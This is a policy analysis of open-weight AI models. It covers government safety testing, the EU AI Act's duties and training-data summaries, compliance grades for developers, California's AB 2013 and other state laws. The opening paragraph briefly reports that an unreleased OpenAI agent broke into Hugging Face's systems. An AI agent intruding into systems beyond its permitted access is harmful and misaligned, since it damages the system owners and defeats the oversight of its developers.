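Open weights make some kinds of scrutiny easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of hacking tests. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so another group can repeat a test years later. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Defenders benefit too. After an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's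 systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). The article also argues that an American ban on Chinese models would leave the rest of the world free to use them.

AISI stresses that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. In June 2026, the US government could order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, but no such order could work for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI published its results on that model in December, after the weights had come out in November, so even an alarming finding could not have led to a recall.

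The argument about how well outsiders can study a model is compatible with the argument about what anyone can do about the findings, but in practice they conflict over timing. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, which left very little time to act on a bad result. Giving testers the weights privately a few weeks before release would allow a full examination while the developer could still change its plans.

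## Disclosure laws and how open-weight developers comply

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of large general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, even if they give the weights away. California added a looser rule in January 2026. Under both laws, developers must describe the data but do not have to release it, and the EU rule covers almost no derivative models.

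### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) count uploading a model to a public hub as placing it on the market, and treat the developer, not the hub, as the provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

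The number of operations used to train a model is approximately six times its parameters times its training tokens (C ≈ 6ND). A model with 7 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold of 10²³ operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens, and recent models of that size usually pass it. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens. Most downloads on Hugging Face are of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, including many search tools that don't generate anything, so these rules probably don't cover most downloads.

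The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties and waives two of them for open-source models. The table adds the main duties from other articles. A model has "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to threaten public health or safety on a large scale.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Waived | Yes |
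| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The Act's test for an open-source model is much looser than the Open Source Initiative's. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The test doesn't require training code or training data, so a weights-only release like Qwen3.8-27B can pass.

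A model's licence can still disqualify it from the waiver. The guidelines rule out licences that bar commercial use, limit the number of users or require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses. Apache 2.0 and MIT should qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because it requires some large companies to sign a separate agreement. The 30% of large American models from 2026 with no clearly stated licence can't easily qualify either. Developers may forbid specific dangerous uses and still keep the waiver.

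The waived technical documentation covers the training process, test results, computing resources and energy use. Closed developers give it only to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which must keep it confidential, so the waiver doesn't directly reduce what the public can learn. But unless the AI Office asks, it may have no record of an open model's training compute, which helps determine whether the developer qualifies for the waiver.

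The Commission kept the training summary and copyright policy requirements for open models because, according to the guidelines, releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data. The audits and scores of open-weight developers support that reasoning.

### Compute thresholds and the rule for modified models

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, even if its training took fewer operations.

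That second power matters for open-weight models because some of the strongest may be below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, comes to about 4 × 10²⁴. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the computing used to generate its private synthetic data, but not the computing used to train a teacher model. A model distilled from a much larger one can therefore stay below the threshold. Outsiders often can't estimate compute to within a factor of two or three, so they can't tell which duties apply to models near the threshold.

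A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It then has to document only its own changes and data. For Olmo 3 32B, which was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 1.8 trillion tokens of further training, far more than almost any fine-tune uses.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²² operations. Qwen's model card gives no token count for Qwen3.8-27B, so a company modifying it might have to use this fallback, which corresponds to about 200 billion tokens:

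3.3 × 10²² / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹.

The limit for modifying the undocumented model is therefore about a ninth of the limit for modifying Olmo 3, although the two are similar in size. When a developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used for training, its customers may have to meet a stricter limit. The difference rarely matters, because a typical fine-tune on a billion tokens uses about half a percent of the lower limit.

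When the original developer continues to train its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. The developer must keep the documentation up to date, but outsiders can have trouble telling which releases a given summary covers.

### Dates and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain these models, and if they no longer have some of the information about the training data, they can say so in the summary and explain why.

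The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand information, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to recall a model from the market, but a recall would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

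The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in Annex III, to December 2027. The delay doesn't affect general-purpose models, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

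### What the training summary asks for

The Commission published the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) nine days before the duty began. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a six-page form with three sections:

- **General information** identifies the developer, the model and the broad types of data, such as text or images.
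- **Data sources** has separate entries for public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from the web, users' data, synthetic data and anything else.
- **Data processing** covers how the developer respected copyright holders' refusals to allow data mining, and how it removed illegal content.

Developers must list the websites from which they crawled the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They also give the names of their crawlers on the form, because website owners need those names to block them. Developers can give less detail about licensed data. According to Slaughter and May, another law firm, a developer must publish the summary on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. For most open-weight models, that includes the model's page on Hugging Face.

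A well-completed form would help a newspaper find out whether a developer had crawled its site, but it would be much less useful to someone studying a model's capabilities. None of the three sections covers training code, compute or benchmark results, and the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A researcher could learn from the form that a developer used a public web archive, but not how often the developer trained the model on each part of it. If the form names a dataset, outsiders could at least search it for contamination.

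Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office monitors whether developers have published a summary, but it doesn't assess individual works or check the entries against the data for copyright compliance. Maynard, who collected several of the published forms, notes that nobody keeps an official register of them and no outside party confirms the answers. Readers therefore have to trust a developer that ticks "no" for users' data.

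### Which open-weight developers have published a summary

Compliance began slowly. Four months after the duty took effect, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's third generation of models. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively but had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. These came from four providers and covered models that were small, open-source or both, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*.

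The researchers wrote 242 checks to grade the summaries. Some test transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct), and others test usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on the document). Four of the first five summaries passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM and the Swiss AI Initiative's for Apertus, while Microsoft's for Phi failed, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press.

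The total had risen to 39 summaries when enforcement began in August and has since reached 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running record kept by the same Dublin group, the AI Accountability Lab. The increase overstates how many developers now comply, because 20 of the 80 summaries are Microsoft's and several of those cover older Phi models. The Lab has graded 64 summaries so far. The table shows a selection for open-weight models.

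| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Mistral, Ministral 3 | C | C |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

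Small and publicly funded European projects have the best grades, so the form is not too burdensome for a small team willing to describe its data. Larger developers of open-weight models do no better than developers of closed models. OpenAI's summary for its closed GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while DeepSeek received a lower grade for transparency and the same grade for usefulness.

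The most common defects are missing details that the form explicitly requests. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the dated versions they used, so nobody could look up the pages. Some wording was too vague to commit the developer to anything. For instance, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content.

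The Lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, IBM's Granite 4 models and Mistral's Devstral. IBM's inclusion is surprising, given its record score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM may not have published the summary that the law requires, despite disclosing a great deal to researchers, or its summary may be hard to find. The Lab found several summaries only by accident, and OpenAI keeps its summaries on a general help page separate from its model documentation.

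The list of missing summaries is incomplete. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM are on neither that list nor the list of published summaries. The count of 46 therefore leaves out the most important gap in the public record, Qwen, which has many derivatives. Ai2's Olmo 3 is also on neither list, although anyone can download its training data, which is far more informative than a summary.

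### The first enforcement steps

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

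More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She didn't name them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not replying. The AI Accountability Lab's record lists an investigation into the summaries, but no fines.

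The regulator's requests may already have led some developers to publish summaries. In early August the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published theirs, though the timing doesn't prove that the requests were the cause. DeepSeek's low grades suggest that a developer can fill in the form without adding much information.

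### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. Orr counts twelve categories of required information, including how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, with no minimum for revenue or compute and no exemption for open models. Fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance counts as a modification and needs its own summary.

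As written, AB 2013 covers many more developers than the EU's rule but requires them to disclose less. It doesn't require a list of crawled websites or, as *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, a searchable list of works. OpenAI's summary names broad groups, such as public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data and users' data, so an illustrator can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a particular drawing. Orr also points out that developers don't explain how their crawlers choose pages, although that choice can favour older, well-linked sites in English.

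xAI, which makes the Grok models, is challenging AB 2013 in court. It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by exposing its trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. At a hearing on 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, but a ruling for xAI could weaken any American law that requires developers to describe their training data.

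### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk rather than training data. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold ten times the EU's, as Chae and colleagues note. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and requires them to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and is similar, but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

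These laws will probably add little documentation of open-weight models. Most developers of such models are too small to be covered, and the leading Chinese models with compute estimates were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Even Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than that. A large American company that released a very large open-weight model would have to publish how it manages catastrophic risks, but not what data it used.

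In the summer of 2026, the debate in Washington was about whether to ban Chinese models rather than how to document them. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" within the previous six weeks. A ban would not have produced any information about how the models were trained. It could also have made records of models' origins less reliable, since people who had already downloaded the weights would have had a reason to remove the original developer's name from their derivatives.

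### Three cases

Suppose a large Chinese laboratory trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and uploads it to Hugging Face under the MIT licence. A small company then fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations and sells the result in Europe and California. Finally, an anonymous hobbyist quantizes the company's version and uploads the copy.

| Rule | Chinese laboratory | Small company | Anonymous uploader |
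|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary and copyright policy | Yes | No, far below a third of the original compute | No |
| EU technical documentation | Waived | No | No |
| AB 2013 summary | Yes, if Californians can use the model | Yes, if fine-tuning materially changed the model | No, because there was no training |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No, too little compute | No | No |

The laboratory would have many more duties if the Commission decided that the model posed systemic risk, or if the model's licence had a clause like Kimi K3's. The laboratory could try to avoid the EU's duties by clearly excluding the EU from the release. Under the guidelines, a European company that built the model into a product anyway would become the provider and would have to summarise training data it had never seen.

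The small company's duty under AB 2013 probably covers only the conversations it added, because the statute concerns data that the developer itself used. None of the laws requires the company to name the laboratory's model as its base. Even if the laboratory publishes an excellent summary, the company's customers may not know that the summary applies to the product they are using.

None of these disclosure rules cover a hobbyist who quantizes a model and uploads it to Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and quantization ordinarily involves no training. If the hobbyist had instead fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards, California's AB 2013 could technically apply, since its definition of a developer includes individuals, but the state would first have to identify the uploader. Hugging Face has no duty to ask who uploaders are, because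 the EU's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as the provider.

Another gap is that the Act doesn't apply to models developed and used only for scientific research, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026). The exemption is sensible for a university experiment, but it could be hard to apply once a research model is on a hub and companies start using it.

### Whether open models should stay exempt

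The case for the EU's exemptions is partly economic. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* stresses that open source promotes research, innovation and growth. A developer that earns nothing from a model has less money for lawyers and paperwork. The rule for modified models has a similar purpose. Requiring full documentation for every fine-tune would discourage many useful ones and fill the AI Office's files with near-duplicates.

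The drafters also assumed, less convincingly, that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions ensures a high level of transparency. Open weights make a model's behaviour easier to examine, but they don't show how the developer trained it. The low transparency scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also count against the assumption.

Chae and colleagues call for baseline disclosure. Their argument is strongest against waiving the requirement to inform downstream companies, because companies that build on a model inherit its flaws. A closed developer can correct its service after a complaint, but a company running downloaded weights has to find and fix problems itself.

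Ending the exemption would reveal little to the public, however. The technical documentation would go to the AI Office in confidence, and only the information for downstream companies would reach the people who use the model. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice scored only slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Outsiders would learn more from stricter enforcement of the training summary, which open developers must already publish, than from extending the confidential duties.

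A better reform would make the waiver depend on what the developer discloses about its data. A project such as Apertus or Olmo 3 would keep the waiver, while a company that published only weights and a vague summary would have to give regulators and downstream companies the full documentation. Small uploaders could stay exempt from everything except naming the base model, which takes almost no effort and would let users find whatever the original developer has published.
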